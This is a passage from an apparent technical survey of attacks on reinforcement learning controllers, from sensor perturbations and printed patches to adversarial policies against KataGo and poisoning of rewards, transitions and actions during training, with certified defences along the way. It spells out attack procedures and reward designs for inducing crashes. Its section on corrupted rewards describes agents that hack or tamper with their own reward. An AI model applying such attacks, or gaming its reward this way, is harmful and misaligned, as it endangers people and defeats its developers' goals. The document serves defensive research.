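A developer who tested the regularised controller only with the step-by-step attack would have concluded that it was immune. Training the controller and a learning attacker in turns, each against the other, gives the best results in the table. Sun and colleagues rank controllers by their average across attacks, but security depends on the result under the worst attack. Their method also does best on that measure for all four robots they tested.

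Fan and colleagues (2026) tested safe robot controllers and found that regularisation reduced the safety cost of their attack, while simple adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. The earlier training methods did not account for attackers who link false observations from one step to the next. *TCRL* (2026) trains controllers against such attacks and imposes limits on both reward and safety cost.

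### Filters and proofs

Another option is to clean the controller's input and leave the controller unchanged. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) passes each observation through three filters and averages the results. One filter adds random noise, one is a network trained to reproduce normal observations, and one keeps only the main patterns in the data. The controller is a DQN that drives on a simulated motorway. FGSM cut its mean reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. With the filters, the reward recovered to 18.38 and the collision rate fell to 0.09. In a simpler merging task, the filters restored the reward to 11.49, nearly its level of 11.93 without an attack.

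On the motorway, no single filter raised the reward above 7.15, so the combination helped a great deal. But the test was weak, because the attack calculated its changes from the DQN alone and ignored the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could calculate the gradient through all three, averaging over the random noise. The description of the attack also gives no value for ε, so readers can't relate the result to a perturbation budget. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for world models, notes more generally that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how researchers test it, and recommends attacks adapted to the defence.

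A *certificate* avoids this problem by covering every attack within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. The price is that the budgets are small. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attack can lower the return by at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and D is the greatest shift in action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state. With γ at 0.99, this is about 19,800 × R_max × D. The return can't fall by more than 200 × R_max anyway, so the bound is useful only if D is below about 1 percentage point. For a DQN, which puts all its probability on one action, D is either 0 or 100 per cent, and the bound helps only if no permitted change ever alters an action.

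Besides scores under attack, Zhang and colleagues report the share of a DQN's actions that they can prove an attacker cannot change. One of their regularised Pong controllers scored a perfect 21 under attack, but its proven share was zero. The only evidence that it was robust came from the attacks they had tried.

*Randomised smoothing* gives stronger proofs by adding Gaussian noise of size σ to each observation before it enters the network. A small deliberate change then gets partly lost in the noise, and a developer can calculate how much. In *policy smoothing*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the guarantee covers a whole episode. Let p be the probability that the noisy controller reaches a chosen score without an attack, and let B limit the L2 size of all the attacker's changes taken together. Then the probability under attack is at least

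Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the vehicle tolerates heavy noise of σ = 0.2 and completes 99 per cent of its trips. Changing all 7,056 pixels of one frame by 0.004 has an L2 size of 0.004 × √7,056 = 0.336, and the guarantee drops to 74 per cent. If the attacker does this to ten frames, or one second of driving, it drops to about 0.1 per cent. The vehicle might still arrive, but the proof no longer says anything useful.

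CROP, another framework from 2021, certifies single actions as well as the total reward. For a DQN, it averages the Q-values over the noise and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. If q₁ and q₂ are the results for the best two actions, no change with an L2 size below

(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can alter the choice. Suppose waiting averages 9 and pulling out 4.6, on a scale from −50 to 10. With σ = 0.2, the certified size is 0.08, about a quarter of what it takes to change every pixel by one brightness step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) takes certification beyond the average return to risk-sensitive measures, which give more weight to bad outcomes. For a vehicle that rarely crashes, that is the more relevant quantity.

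### Changes that a physical attacker can make

Nobody can paint a road so that each pixel in a camera image changes by 0.001, and many of these attacks would be lost in an ordinary camera's output anyway. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, and Huang and colleagues note that it vanishes when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format, which they offer as proof that the change is invisible. All seven of the perturbation limits that Sun and colleagues used against DQNs are this small or smaller. To make such a change, the attacker must therefore alter the numbers after the software has converted the image, just before they enter the network. An attacker with that much access to the vehicle's computer could probably send commands to the steering instead.

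Pan and colleagues tested a physical attack that uses a printed patch. They trained a DQN to drive a toy robot around a closed playground, then designed a patch to make it choose a harmful action. To allow for bad placement and imperfect colours, they optimised the patch over many random crops, rotations and changes of brightness, and they tested it from 50 viewing angles. With the patch straight ahead, the attack worked 55 per cent of the time when they designed the patch using the network's weights, and 50 per cent when they could only query the network. With the patch to the left, the figures were 33 and 29 per cent. These rates are well below what the same kinds of attack achieve in simulation, but a vehicle makes many decisions while a patch is in view, which gives the attack many chances to work.

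A physical object also can't change from frame to frame to suit the attacker, but a fixed alteration can be almost as effective. In the TORCS driving simulator, with a budget of 0.05, Pan and colleagues calculated a single alteration from the first ten frames and applied it to all the later ones. The reward over 500 frames fell from 571 to 9. Calculating a new FGSM alteration for every frame lowered it to 6, while a fixed pattern of random noise had no effect.

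The small-change model fits other sensors better than it fits cameras. Zhang and colleagues introduce it with the example of a car whose satellite position is slightly wrong. An attacker or the receiver itself can cause a bounded error of this kind. If a controller observes only a few position and speed readings, making it withstand the worst error within ε is useful whatever the cause.

Most published defences for cameras assume the wrong perturbation budget. A patch that covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each by 0.5 has an L2 size of 10, about 30 times that of the one-step change to a whole frame, and at that size the smoothing guarantee above falls to practically zero. The delivery firm would learn more by letting its testers use the vehicle's own model weights to design a patch of fixed printed size, then counting failures over complete approaches to the patch from different angles.

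## Attacks through the surroundings, other agents and actuators

An attacker who can't alter the delivery vehicle's sensor readings can still move a barrier, drive another car in front of it, or interfere with its steering. The vehicle's own sensors then report the truth throughout. In the state-adversarial decision process, the attacker falsifies the observation and the world responds normally to the victim's action. Here the attacker affects the next state directly. An attacker who takes part in the scene with an action b changes it to

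s′ ~ P(· | s, a, b)

where ~ means "is drawn from". An attacker who tampers with an actuator replaces the victim's action a with a†:

s′ ~ P(· | s, a†)

Comparing the camera with the laser range-finder reveals neither attack, because both sensors are accurate. Comparing the network's command with the wheels' movement could reveal the tampered actuator, but there is no such check for a car that drives badly on purpose.

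### Opponents trained against one victim

An *adversarial policy* is a policy that an attacker trains to make a particular victim fail, using only actions that any participant could take. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on pairs of simulated robots that compete at football penalties, sumo wrestling and blocking a runner. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints, so the attacker can influence what the victim observes by moving its own body.

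The victims had learned by *self-play*, in which a controller trains against earlier versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues then froze the victims, which left the attacker with an ordinary decision process, as in attacks on observations, and they solved it with PPO. The attacker receives a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It needs unlimited play against the victim but not access to the victim's weights. Training the attacker took 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's total, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

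In the blocking game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line behind its opponent. A normal opponent stopped it in 47 per cent of games, and the adversary stopped it in 86 per cent. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check that the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues masked its view. They replaced the opponent's joint positions with fixed values from a typical start of the game and left everything else unchanged. The opponents' win rates were:

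| Opponent | Runner sees the opponent | Runner's view masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking the runner's view of its opponent made it worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable by the adversary. The adversary therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, even though those observations were all accurate.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result in this game, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time. Such opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time in the penalty game, however, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the adversary's success there. In sumo, an adversary that lies down loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. Gleave and colleagues had changed the rules so that a robot that falls before any contact loses, where the original game declared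 a draw. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than normal opponents did.

The attack did much worse when the sumo wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer joint positions to vary, 15 on the four-legged robot compared with 24 on the humanoid. They may be right, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

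Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. Runners trained only against the adversary lost their ability to play a normal opponent. Training against both kinds of opponent worked better, although the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the old one had. They won by tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had removed the original weakness and that the attacker had to use a cruder method.

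An attacker would struggle to train such a policy against a real vehicle on the street, because 20 million steps at ten decisions a second would take 23 days of continuous driving beside it. The attack becomes practical when the attacker can run a copy of the vehicle's policy in a simulator.

### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger victim might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program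 examines before each move.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The attacker's program searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The program learned only from its own moves in games against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and progressing to stronger ones.

The first successful attack made KataGo pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won because the scoring rules for computer Go gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search and used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. A rule that prevented premature passes stopped it completely.

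Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

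The same adversary loses to human amateurs even though it beats a program that beats professionals, so a ranking by general skill is a poor guide to who can defeat whom.

The adversary won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. But one of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time without computer assistance. Keeping a controller's network private is therefore a weak defence if a similar network is public and its failures are simple enough for a person to learn.

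### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a May 2023 version of the defended network, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second was a new Go program, trained from scratch with a *vision transformer* instead of the *convolutional* network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise.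 A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

They judged each defence by training a fresh attacker against it. The table also includes a result at deeper search from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI about the same experiments:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or the new program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
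| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | The same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker, trained for longer | 65,536 | 42% |
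| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The other attacks all use rings of stones.

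The defences did help. The new attacker wins 81 per cent of games when the defended program uses 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so it has much less opportunity to win than the original attacker had. But the program is already superhuman at 512 visits, and training the new attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing that went into the program.

Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing, and the hard part is finding enough attacks to train on. In a comment on the LessWrong forum version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that there are combinatorially many possible ring positions, and that an attacker has little reason to look for another once one works. The handful of variants in the table therefore doesn't show how many remain.

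Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause and that self-play was a likely one, since a program that plays only itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. Results from Ju, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicate both conclusions. They mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network and tested it on 24 existing games played by the cyclic adversary. The measured probability of a successful attack was 23.91 per cent, compared with 70.44 per cent for a purely convolutional network. The type of network therefore seems to matter, although the attacker in these games could not adapt to the new network, and KataGo's first defence had also done well against an attacker that didn't adapt. Both networks had learned from human games, so a convolutional network can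 have the weakness without any self-play, perhaps because people also seldom build the rings that the attack relies on.

### Why average play gives no floor

A program's average result depends on which opponents it meets. If p(ν) is the share of games against opponent ν and W(π, ν) is the victim's win rate against it, then

average = Σ p(ν) W(π, ν), while worst case = min over ν of W(π, ν)

A program could win 99.9 per cent of its games and still lose every game to an opponent it meets once in 1,000 games. If testing never includes that opponent, the average win rate contains no information about how the program plays against it.

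Idealised self-play would close this gap by converging to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can gain by exploiting the policy, but real training doesn't reach that point. Go should have been a favourable case, because the programs are far better than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well doesn't conflict with playing robustly. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but the results still rule out the general claim that enough skill brings robustness. For example, a delivery firm whose vehicle has driven a million kilometres among ordinary motorists has learned very little about how the vehicle would respond to a driver trained against it.

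### Other road users

Unlike Go players, road users normally cooperate. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the optimal policy for a cooperative task may be exploitable. A vehicle has to assume that oncoming cars will stay in their lane, or it could never drive at all. A collision with a car that breaks this assumption isn't necessarily evidence of a bad policy.

In a ramming experiment by Behzadan and Munir, a trained car hit both of its targets, one driven by a deep reinforcement learning policy and the other by a conventional controller. They defined three aims for the attacking car, which were hitting the target itself, making the target hit something else, and pushing the target onto a different path, but tested only the first. The reward was 200 for a collision, minus the distance to the target, so the car could learn to approach before it had ever hit anything. Which target is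 safer depends on the measure. The attacking car needed about 890 training episodes against the learned policy and 470 against the conventional controller, and it also took longer to hit the learned policy. However, it earned a higher return against the learned policy, 15,400 compared with 13,900, which Behzadan and Munir interpret as a sign of weaker robustness.

An induced collision would be more useful to an attacker who wants to avoid damage and blame. For this aim, Behzadan and Munir suggest the reward

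R = η_T C_T − d − η_A C_A

where d is the distance between the cars, and η_T and η_A are 1 if the target or the attacker is in a collision and 0 otherwise. C_T and C_A set how much those collisions count. If both are 200, ramming earns nothing because the two terms cancel, while making the delivery vehicle swerve into a parked van earns 200 minus the distance. Since nobody ran this version in the study, it supports the possibility of such an attack but gives no success rate.

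*ARC* comes closer to testing the victim's mistakes because every crash in it is avoidable. The attacker earns more reward as the gap to the following vehicle shrinks, so it learns from near misses as well as collisions. The road's friction coefficient also varied between 0.4 and 1.0 during training. At 8 metres per second, the braking distance is about 8.2 metres at the lowest friction and 3.3 metres at the highest, so a manoeuvre that is harmless on a dry street may leave too little room to brake on a wet one.

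### Changing the action on its way to the motor

An attacker between the network and the steering doesn't need to persuade the network of anything. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two versions of the problem. In one, the attacker's action b replaces the controller's action a with probability ρ:

a† = a with probability 1 − ρ, and b with probability ρ

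In the other, which requires continuous actions such as steering angles, the attacker perturbs every action. Written as a mixture, this is

a† = (1 − ρ) a + ρ b

Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), the network outputs 0, the attacker wants +1, and ρ is 0.1. With replacement, the vehicle steers straight nine times in ten and fully right one time in ten. With mixing, it steers 0.1 to the right every time. The average steering is the same, but the two attacks require different responses. The vehicle can observe a steady drift and steer against it, but to survive an occasional full turn, it must already have enough clearance.

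Robust training can also change the route. Waiting behind the parked van has an expected return of 9, and pulling out has an expected return of 4.6. If an attacker can replace waiting with pulling out one time in ten, the value of waiting falls to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 8.56, ignoring later interference. It is then better to take a side street with an expected return of 8.8, where no single wrong action does much harm.

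Tessler and colleagues trained controllers for simulated robots against such attackers. The resulting policies performed better both with and without disturbances, whereas training against false observations often worsens performance under ordinary conditions. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the interference acts as regularisation, discouraging policies that work only if every action is executed exactly.

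In the replacement model, chance decides when the attacker gets control, which suits faults better than attacks. With ρ at 0.1, a run of five replaced actions starts at any given step with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a ten-minute trip of 6,000 decisions has roughly a 5 per cent chance of containing one. An attacker with access to the steering cable could choose the five steps beside the van. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives an algorithm that learns the best policy for the replacement model from nearly the fewest possible trials, but it still assumes that the timing is random.

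Lee and colleagues drop that assumption in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). Their attacker has a limited budget to spread across actuators and, in the stronger version, across time steps:

Σₜ ‖a†ₜ − aₜ‖ ≤ B

With a budget of B = 1 over ten steps, the attacker could shift the steering by 0.1 at every step, or save it all for two shifts of 0.5 when the van is close. Planning how to divide the budget across steps made the attacks more damaging.

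The budget also depends on what counts as an action. Demontis and colleagues note that a driving network may output either motor commands or high-level instructions, such as "change lane", that other software turns into a sequence of movements. Altering a single high-level instruction can therefore misdirect the vehicle for several seconds. If the controller is still learning, altered actions also corrupt its training.

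*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) tested command attacks combined with false sensor data on a humanoid robot that had to reach a goal. Software agents took turns developing attacks and defences. Without a defence, attacks disrupted 30 of 40 runs. With the defences active, the robot reached the goal in 11 of 90 runs against attacks that had succeeded without a defence, and in 14 of 30 runs against attacks that had failed without one. All eight runs with a defence and no attack succeeded, so the defensive filters were not harmful in themselves. They may have reacted badly to mildly altered data, though some of the difference could be chance. Either way, defences need testing against weak attacks as well as strong ones.

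### Compromised team members

When vehicles cooperate, an attacker who controls one of them can harm the rest without tampering with their sensors. In the StarCraft II experiment by Lin and colleagues, deceiving one agent made its team lose every game, even though its teammates' observations remained accurate and they responded correctly to the deceived agent's bad actions.

A false message can lead to true observations. Suppose the first vehicle in a convoy announces that it is braking hard when it isn't. The second vehicle brakes in response. The third can confirm with its own range-finder that the second is slowing down, so it brakes too and passes on a message that is now correct. Only the second vehicle had a chance to detect the false message. Checking individual messages therefore misses most of the spread between agents that Standen, Kim and Szabo emphasise in their survey.

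How far the harm travels depends on how the team shares information. In the convoy, compromising the first vehicle affects every other, while compromising the last affects none of those ahead. Now suppose instead that five vehicles agree on a speed by repeatedly averaging everyone's reports. Four start at 10 metres per second, and the compromised one always reports 15. After k rounds, the honest vehicles travel at

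15 − 5 × 0.8ᵏ

The speed is 11 after one round and about 14.5 after ten. The attacker has only one vote in five but eventually sets the speed for all of them. An agent's position matters in the convoy but not among the five equals. This may be one reason why the 2026 methods of Standen and colleagues for choosing an agent and a message helped in only half of their scenarios.

If the vehicles used the median report, the honest ones would stay at 10 unless at least three of the five colluded. But the median would also discard a true warning from a single vehicle that had seen the cyclist behind the van, because the other four could not distinguish that warning from an attack.

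## Attacks on rewards and experience during training

An attacker who interferes while a controller is still learning can change the policy itself, and the bad behaviour may continue after the interference stops. The attacker can do this by tampering with the observations, rewards, transitions or actions the controller learns from. To deceive a controller that is already trained, an attacker has to keep interfering for as long as the harm is meant to last.

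### Inducing a policy through false observations

In their 2017 attack on the Pong controller, Behzadan and Munir used observations. The attacker makes two preparations before the victim starts training:

1. It trains its own DQN on a reward of its choosing. In the experiment this was the negative of the game score, so the network learned to lose.
2. It creates a surrogate of the victim with random weights.

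It then repeats four steps while the victim trains:

3. It reads the victim's observation, action, reward and next observation.
4. It looks up the action that the losing policy would take next.
5. It alters the next observation so that the surrogate's target copy gives that action the highest value.
6. It shows the altered observation to the victim, and trains the surrogate on the same step so that it keeps pace.

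The false observation enters the calculation of the victim's learning target. It also causes the victim to play the losing move, so the experience memory fills with losing play. This second effect grows as the victim takes fewer random actions.

The victim's score soon fell below that of an unattacked DQN, and it kept losing. Behzadan and Munir later wrote that the victim reached a policy that always lost in almost as many steps as normal training needs to reach its best play. However, these scores were measured while the attack was still running. Even a victim with a sound policy would lose if every frame misled it, so the result doesn't show how much of the bad play would have continued after the attack stopped.

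In a later study of Pong and Breakout, the attacker altered each observation with a fixed probability, starting when the DQN was at or near its best performance. Performance fell and then recovered fully at probabilities of 20 and 40 per cent, but never recovered at 80 and 100 per cent. When the attacker later altered every frame, the agents that had recovered did almost as well as unattacked ones, so the partial attack had trained them to resist.

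Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the memory holds enough altered steps for the random samples to represent them. That could explain why recovery is delayed, but not why altering even more steps prevents it. A simpler explanation is that the victim needs some true records to recover. Each record holds two observations, so if the attacker alters each observation independently with probability p, the share of wholly true records is (1 − p)², which is 36 per cent at p = 0.4 and 4 per cent at p = 0.8.

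### The corrupted reward channel

An attacker who can change the reward doesn't need to deceive the network's vision. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separate the true reward Ṙ from the reward R̂ that the controller receives:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function C can differ from state to state. The controller still aims to earn true reward, and its *regret* is how much less true reward it earns than a controller that knew the true rewards from the start.

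Their impossibility result is that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Suppose a vehicle receives a reward of 0.9 on the main road and 0.1 on a side street. These rewards may be true, or corruption may have swapped them, so that the side street is really worth 0.9. The vehicle receives the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it always takes the main road, its regret per trip is 0 if the rewards are true and 0.8 if they were swapped. Choosing between the roads with equal probability gives a regret of 0.4 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible here and half that of the worst policy.

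Knowing that corruption is rare isn't enough to protect a controller either. Everitt and colleagues construct easy environments with at most two corrupt states, where a controller that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward still does almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that could be corrupt, its long-run regret is 0.99 per step, where the largest reward is 1.

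### Does a controller that tampers with its own reward belong in a threat model?

The function C represents corruption regardless of who caused it. Everitt and colleagues use it for both a hijacked reward channel and a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They also cite a real case in which a program trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. Another of their examples is *wireheading*, in which an agent takes over its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward.

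A rival could corrupt the delivery vehicle's reward from outside by forging satellite positions. The reward might also be corrupted from inside if the position fix jumps forward under a bridge and the vehicle learns to drive back and forth there. This requires no malice, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the observed reward.

Behzadan and Munir treat a problem as a security issue only if an adversary intends it, which excludes the bridge, although they use the same formula to describe reward attacks. Excluding it is also practical, because a threat model limits the attacker's budget and self-tampering has no natural limit. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is always within ε of the true one, but noted that all their examples violate this assumption. A proof that the vehicle withstands false rewards of up to 0.1 therefore doesn't apply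 to the bridge.

However, both problems come through the same channel, and an attacker can combine them by creating a spot like the bridge and letting the agent find it during training. The best solution is probably to list self-tampering under the attack surface as a route that needs no attacker, and to test for it separately. The developer would look for behaviour that earns a high recorded reward but delivers few parcels.

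### The smallest reward attack

A controller with one state and two actions receives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0.8 for the second, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always taking the first action gives a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Taking the second once and the first afterwards gives 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, so the controller learns to take the first.

Now suppose an attacker cuts the reward for the first action to 0.7. Always taking the second action earns 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. Taking the first action once and the second from then on earns 0.7 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.9. The second action is now better by 0.1, so a learner that works correctly will choose it.

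The attacker could also cut the first reward by 0.15 and raise the second by 0.15, which gives the same margin of 0.1. The total change is still 0.3, but the largest single change is only 0.15, so this attack is easier to fit within a budget that limits the largest change but not one that limits the total.

### Poisoning a batch of recordings

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that uses a fixed set of records and never explores. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities, and calculates the best policy. The attacker changes only the rewards, before learning starts.

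They prove that for any policy, some set of false rewards will teach it to this learner. The proof sets no limit on the changes to the rewards, so an attack that is always feasible may still require large ones. The required changes grow with how much worse the target policy originally was, and the attacker can estimate their size from the data in advance.

The attacker can also choose how to spread the changes. Suppose the dataset has 100 records of the first action above, each with a reward of 1. To bring the average down to 0.7, the attacker can subtract 0.3 from every reward or 30 from a single one. If the learner rejects rewards outside the range −1 to 1, the attacker must change at least 15 rewards from 1 to −1.

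One experiment used a simulated vehicle whose controller fits a linear model of motion and a quadratic cost to 400 recorded steps. The controller learned to drive to the origin from the original data, but after the data was poisoned, it learned to stop near a point one unit away. The attacker typically changed a reward by about 0.04, while the rewards were typically about 5.6 in size. However, the destination was almost the only difference between the two policies. The attacker also couldn't have chosen just any policy, because this kind of controller can learn only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost.

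### Poisoning the environment and the actions

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, consider an attacker who changes either the rewards or the transition probabilities. The victim tries to maximize its average reward over an infinite horizon. By changing the rewards, the attacker can again make any policy optimal. It can compute the changes efficiently because it only has to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in one state. With 20 states and 4 actions, that means 60 comparisons instead of about a trillion.

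Attacking through the transitions is harder than attacking through the rewards, and sometimes impossible. In the one-state example, changing the transitions achieves nothing because every action leads back to the same state. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) later extended the work to an attacker who can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

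The attacks also cover victims that learn online, provided that their average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The attacker wants the share of steps on which the victim departs from the target policy to shrink towards zero as well. A good learning algorithm helps the attacker because it reliably finds the best policy in the poisoned environment. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also relies on the victim learning well. Its attacker knows nothing about the victim's algorithm and assumes only that it can find near-optimal actions in the time available.

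In *action poisoning*, the attacker replaces the actions of a victim that is still learning. Suppose the one-state controller has a third action with a reward of 0.1. Whenever the controller chooses the first action, the attacker substitutes the third. The controller records a reward of 0.1 for the first action and comes to prefer the second. The attacker needs the third action because replacing the first with the second would only make both appear to have a reward of 0.8.

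Once the victim prefers the action the attacker wants, the attacker interferes only when the victim tries something else. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) shows that the number of altered actions can then grow as slowly as the logarithm of the training time. Extending training from a thousand steps to a million would roughly double that number. A saboteur at the vehicle's steering cable could therefore be active early on and almost idle later, when engineers look most closely at the results. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a less direct attack, which influences training through the behaviour of a second agent.

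### Attackers who follow the learning

All the reward attacks above can use a fixed rule, such as "always subtract 0.3 from the first action". Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind the state-adversarial decision process, ask what an attacker gains by watching the victim's Q-values and adjusting each false reward to them. No single reward may change by more than Δ. For Q-learning with a table of values, they prove two limits:

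- If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-values in any state, the victim eventually learns the optimal policy, whatever the attacker does.
- If Δ is above (1 + γ)/2 times the largest amount by which a wanted action falls short of the best alternative, the attacker can enforce the wanted policy on all but a finite number of steps.

In the one-state example both gaps are 0.2, so the limits are 0.01 and 0.19. For Δ between these limits, the two results don't determine whether an attack works. In this example, a fixed attack works with any Δ above 0.1, by cutting the first reward and raising the second. The lower limit is conservative because it allows for a false reward of Δ at every step, which could shift a Q-value by up to ten times Δ. With γ at 0.99 and the same gap, the limits would be 0.001 and 0.199, so the range not covered by either result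 is wider for controllers that plan further ahead.

The main advantage of an adaptive attack over a fixed one is speed. A fixed attack has to wait until the victim happens to visit each state the attacker wants to poison. Suppose one such state lies ten steps in a direction the victim dislikes, and the victim chooses between two actions at random one time in ten. It then takes each disliked step with a probability of 0.05, and all ten in a row about once in 10 trillion attempts. An adaptive attacker rewards each step towards that state, changes the victim's preference there, and works back towards the start. The time this takes grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas a fixed attack can take exponentially long. The faster attack needs a larger Δ, and polynomial time is guaranteed only if the attacker wants to change few states.

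The four theoretical studies differ in what their attackers must know:

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Victim | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch rewards (Ma and colleagues) | All the records and the learning method | Calculates a policy from a table of averages | Some false rewards teach any chosen policy |
| Environment (Rakhsha and colleagues) | The true rewards and transitions, but not the algorithm | Plans for the highest average reward | False rewards can make any policy the best; false transitions sometimes can't |
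| Adaptive rewards (Zhang and colleagues) | The environment, the algorithm and the current Q-values | Q-learning with a table | Certain failure below one limit on Δ, success above another |
| Actions (Liu and Lai) | In the black-box version, only what it observes during training | UCB-H, an algorithm that favours actions it is unsure about | The victim follows the attacker's policy very frequently, at logarithmic cost |

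None of these guarantees applies directly to deep networks, but in experiments Zhang and colleagues found effective attacks on a DQN by training the attacker with deep reinforcement learning.

Access may be easier to get than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues point out that many systems take their rewards from users' clicks or comments. If the delivery firm trained its vehicle on customers' ratings, any customer could write to the reward channel, though few would know the Q-values.

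Han and colleagues' reward-flipping attack is a cruder adaptive attack. As Behzadan and Munir describe it, the attacker calculates how strongly each reward in a batch affects the training loss and flips the sign of the most influential one. When the attacker could tamper with at most 5 per cent of the experiences at each step, the victim learned more slowly but still found the optimal actions given enough time.

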